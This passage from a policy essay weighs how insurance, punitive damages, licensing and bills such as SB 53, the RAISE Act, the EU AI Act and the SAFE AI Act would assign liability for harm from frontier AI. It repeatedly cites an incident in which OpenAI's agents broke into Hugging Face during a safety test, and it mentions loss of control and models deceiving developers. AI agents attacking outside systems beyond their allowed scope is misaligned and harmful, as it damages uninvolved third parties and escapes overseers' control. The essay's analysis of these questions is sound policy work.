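A law could require developers to carry insurance. With $150 billion of cover on top of the developer's own $50 billion, the developer and its insurer would together expect to pay $2 billion, and the share of the harm they bear would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. But the insurer has to charge careful developers less, because if everyone pays the same premium, a developer gains nothing from preventing losses that the insurer would cover. That is difficult because insurers set premiums from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes.

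Insurers may also be unable to sell that much cover. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. Federal law caps their liability at roughly that amount. That much cover would raise the share only from 0.1 to 0.13. Insurance would be much more useful for an incident the size of the Hugging Face break-in, especially if the developer were small.

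In a longer 2024 article, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. Whenever a smaller incident shows that a developer risked causing a disaster it could not pay for, the developer would pay for that risk in advance. In the example, $4.5 billion of the expected harm would go unpaid. If the chance of a small warning incident is 30%, punitive damages of $15 billion for that incident would cover the missing $4.5 billion in expectation, and the developer could afford them. If the chance is only 5%, the damages would have to be $90 billion, which is more than the company owns.

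A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and developers would have a strong reason to hide their near misses. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If an incident did $10 million of actual damage, the punitive award would usually have to stay below $100 million, far less than $15 billion. A legislature might avoid the limit by calling the payment a civil penalty, but somebody would still have to set the amount.

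*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an opposite approach in which the law would protect companies from liability if they accepted outside audits and disclosed their practices. This might reveal near misses, but it would also leave victims without compensation, and companies that already had immunity would gain less from further precautions.

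A licence, by contrast, can stop a model before anyone is hurt, and it doesn't depend on the developer's assets. The United States had something close to licensing by mid-2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Three days later OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face. Requiring permission to release a model doesn't limit what the developer does with models in its own tests.

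Officials who issue licences also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they will be blamed for a disaster they allowed but get little blame for delaying a useful model. Judges deciding whether to release a defendant face a similar incentive. Political pressure may push officials towards approval if the developer has friends in government. Published criteria would limit both problems, though officials would struggle to write good ones for models that change every few months.

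### Who answers to whom

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, separate a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. They studied how American states govern their own AI systems, and found that North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people affected by AI while stating that this creates no enforceable right. The distinction is just as useful for laws on frontier developers:

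| | The developer answers to | For | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office, attorney general | Safety plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New state office, attorney general | Safety plans, incident reports | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Assessing and reducing risks, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
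| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured individuals | Harm from defective products | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, third parties | Safety standards, harm from unintended actions | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approval before release | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Independent evaluation | Revised bill |

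California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Staff who face retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under SB 53, but outsiders harmed by a model must rely on other laws, as California did when it sued OpenAI.

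SB 53 requires developers to publish plans for managing risks but doesn't require the plans to be adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about a risk it considers unimportant. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The criticism is fair, although a bad published plan could at least help a victim's lawyer prove negligence. As with New York City's hiring law, developers may respond by promising as little as possible.

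SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in caused neither, so it would have qualified only on another ground, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

The legislature's original version of the RAISE Act was stricter and required reasonable safety protocols, but New York's governor signed it on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to SB 53. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

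European fines are much larger, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in sales. The rules are less clear about which incidents a developer has to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that serious cybersecurity breaches should count. The Commission says they do, but only in documents that do not bind companies or courts.

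The Product Liability Directive is the only one of these European and state laws meant to compensate people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person injured by a defective product can recover damages from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

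Even so, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, it excludes data used for professional purposes, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, so it would do little for someone wrongly accused by a fraud detector. Where national law already allowed a claim, the proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped in both kinds of case by making it easier to prove that a company's fault caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

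### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would set safety rules and give outsiders a legal claim. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. It includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that the draft text followed on 2 December.

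In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate one bill stronger than its two main rivals. Under that bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight of its research.

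The most important rule for outsiders would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits this rule almost exactly, since OpenAI's agents took an unintended action against a company that had no part in the test. Liability is harder to assign in the British test, because Anthropic built the model but the AI Security Institute chose the settings. Making Anthropic pay for everything would give the institute little reason to choose safer settings.

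Another 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute deals with this by making developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable. A victim can then collect the full amount from any of them, which spares the victim the problem of many hands. The companies divide the cost among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which a frontier developer passes its liability to other businesses.

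Testing before internal use would at least partly fill the gap that GPT-5.6 exposed. But ExploitGym was itself a safety test, so a duty to test models earlier would also need rules on how to test them safely. The third-party claim would not solve the judgment-proof problem, so protection against the largest harms would have to come from the standards and the power to block a model.

The bill's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, those measures would not apply until autumn 2028.

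Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards but, like the other two bills, would let the government block dangerous models. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. In July's original version of FRONTIER, a new Commerce Department official would license and oversee these organisations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That is more oversight than New York City's bias auditors face, though a verifier paid by the developer would have the same reason to please its client. The July version also treated any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical incident, even if no one was injured.

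A law's harm threshold could determine whether it covers ordinary victims. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft in which Anthropic proposed letting the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high threshold makes sense for a power to ban a product, but it would make much less sense for compensation, because an outsider who loses $2 million bears the same loss whether or not anyone else was hurt.

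None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January, when the Democrats take control, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce their bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

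### The case against more liability

The strongest economic objection to making developers pay for all the harm their models cause is that they don't keep all the benefits either. A model might bring society $10 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected harm while earning its developer $2 billion. Releasing it would leave society $5 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. In practice, developers may keep an even smaller share of the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created.

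Delaying a model can lead to deaths if it would have helped to find a treatment. Liability has driven useful products off the market before. In the 1980s, lawsuits over side effects led several American vaccine makers to stop production, and shortages followed. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a small tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Manufacturers got broad protection from lawsuits in return.

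The same arrangement could work for small harms from AI, but a flat tax would give a careless developer no reason to take more care. Vaccines also go through years of trials before a regulator approves them. As Fletcher argued about nonreciprocal risks, a benefit to society does not cancel the victim's claim. If a valuable model would lose money under full liability, the government can subsidise it from taxes.

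CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worried they would discourage development. The White House's enthusiasm for liability is hard to reconcile with that worry, because an unpredictable lawsuit can discourage a developer at least as much as a clear rule.

Proving causation is a more technical problem, and it may be the worst one in misuse cases. Suppose criminals have a 2% chance of carrying out an attack without a model's help and a 3% chance with it. If the attack happens, there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference. Courts normally require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer would pay nothing, even though its model made the attack 50% more likely. If the model had raised the chance of an attack to 5%, the probability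 that it made the difference would be 60%, and the developer would have to pay for all of the harm.

Courts could instead make the developer pay a third of the damage in the first case and 60% in the second. That would give the developer the right incentive if anyone could estimate the probabilities, but each side's experts would probably disagree widely. Causation is much easier to prove when a developer's own agents do the damage, because the developer has the records. A rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act could start with those cases. Neither approach would do much about a model that anyone can download from a developer abroad, because that developer may keep no records of the model's use and own nothing an American court can seize.

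Regulation can reduce the need to settle these questions after a disaster, but victims should still be able to sue. In a separate list of conditions for a federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits. Otherwise, a developer that passed an inadequate test would have no financial reason to fix a danger it discovered later.

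### What developers have asked the public

Under liability and licensing rules, the developer still decides which risks to propose. Two companies have invited the public to help decide a narrower question, how a finished model should behave.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles, and less biased on a standard test. Anthropic took only one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, for the next generation of Claude.

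OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the passages that respondents disagreed with and kept others.

Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on the constitution it published in January 2026. Experts can spot problems that a survey would miss. But a panel the company picks has less claim to speak for the public than the 1,000 people who took part in 2023, and neither group could veto anything.

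These exercises gave people even less influence over the risk than Amsterdam's welfare claimants had, since the claimants' council could examine a particular system and tell the city to stop. The companies asked what a model should say about politics or when it should refuse a request, but not whether to train a more dangerous model or run its tests with the monitoring switched off. The monitoring question requires technical knowledge, so a survey would be a poor way to settle it. An elected legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator with access to the models could check whether a developer was staying within that limit.
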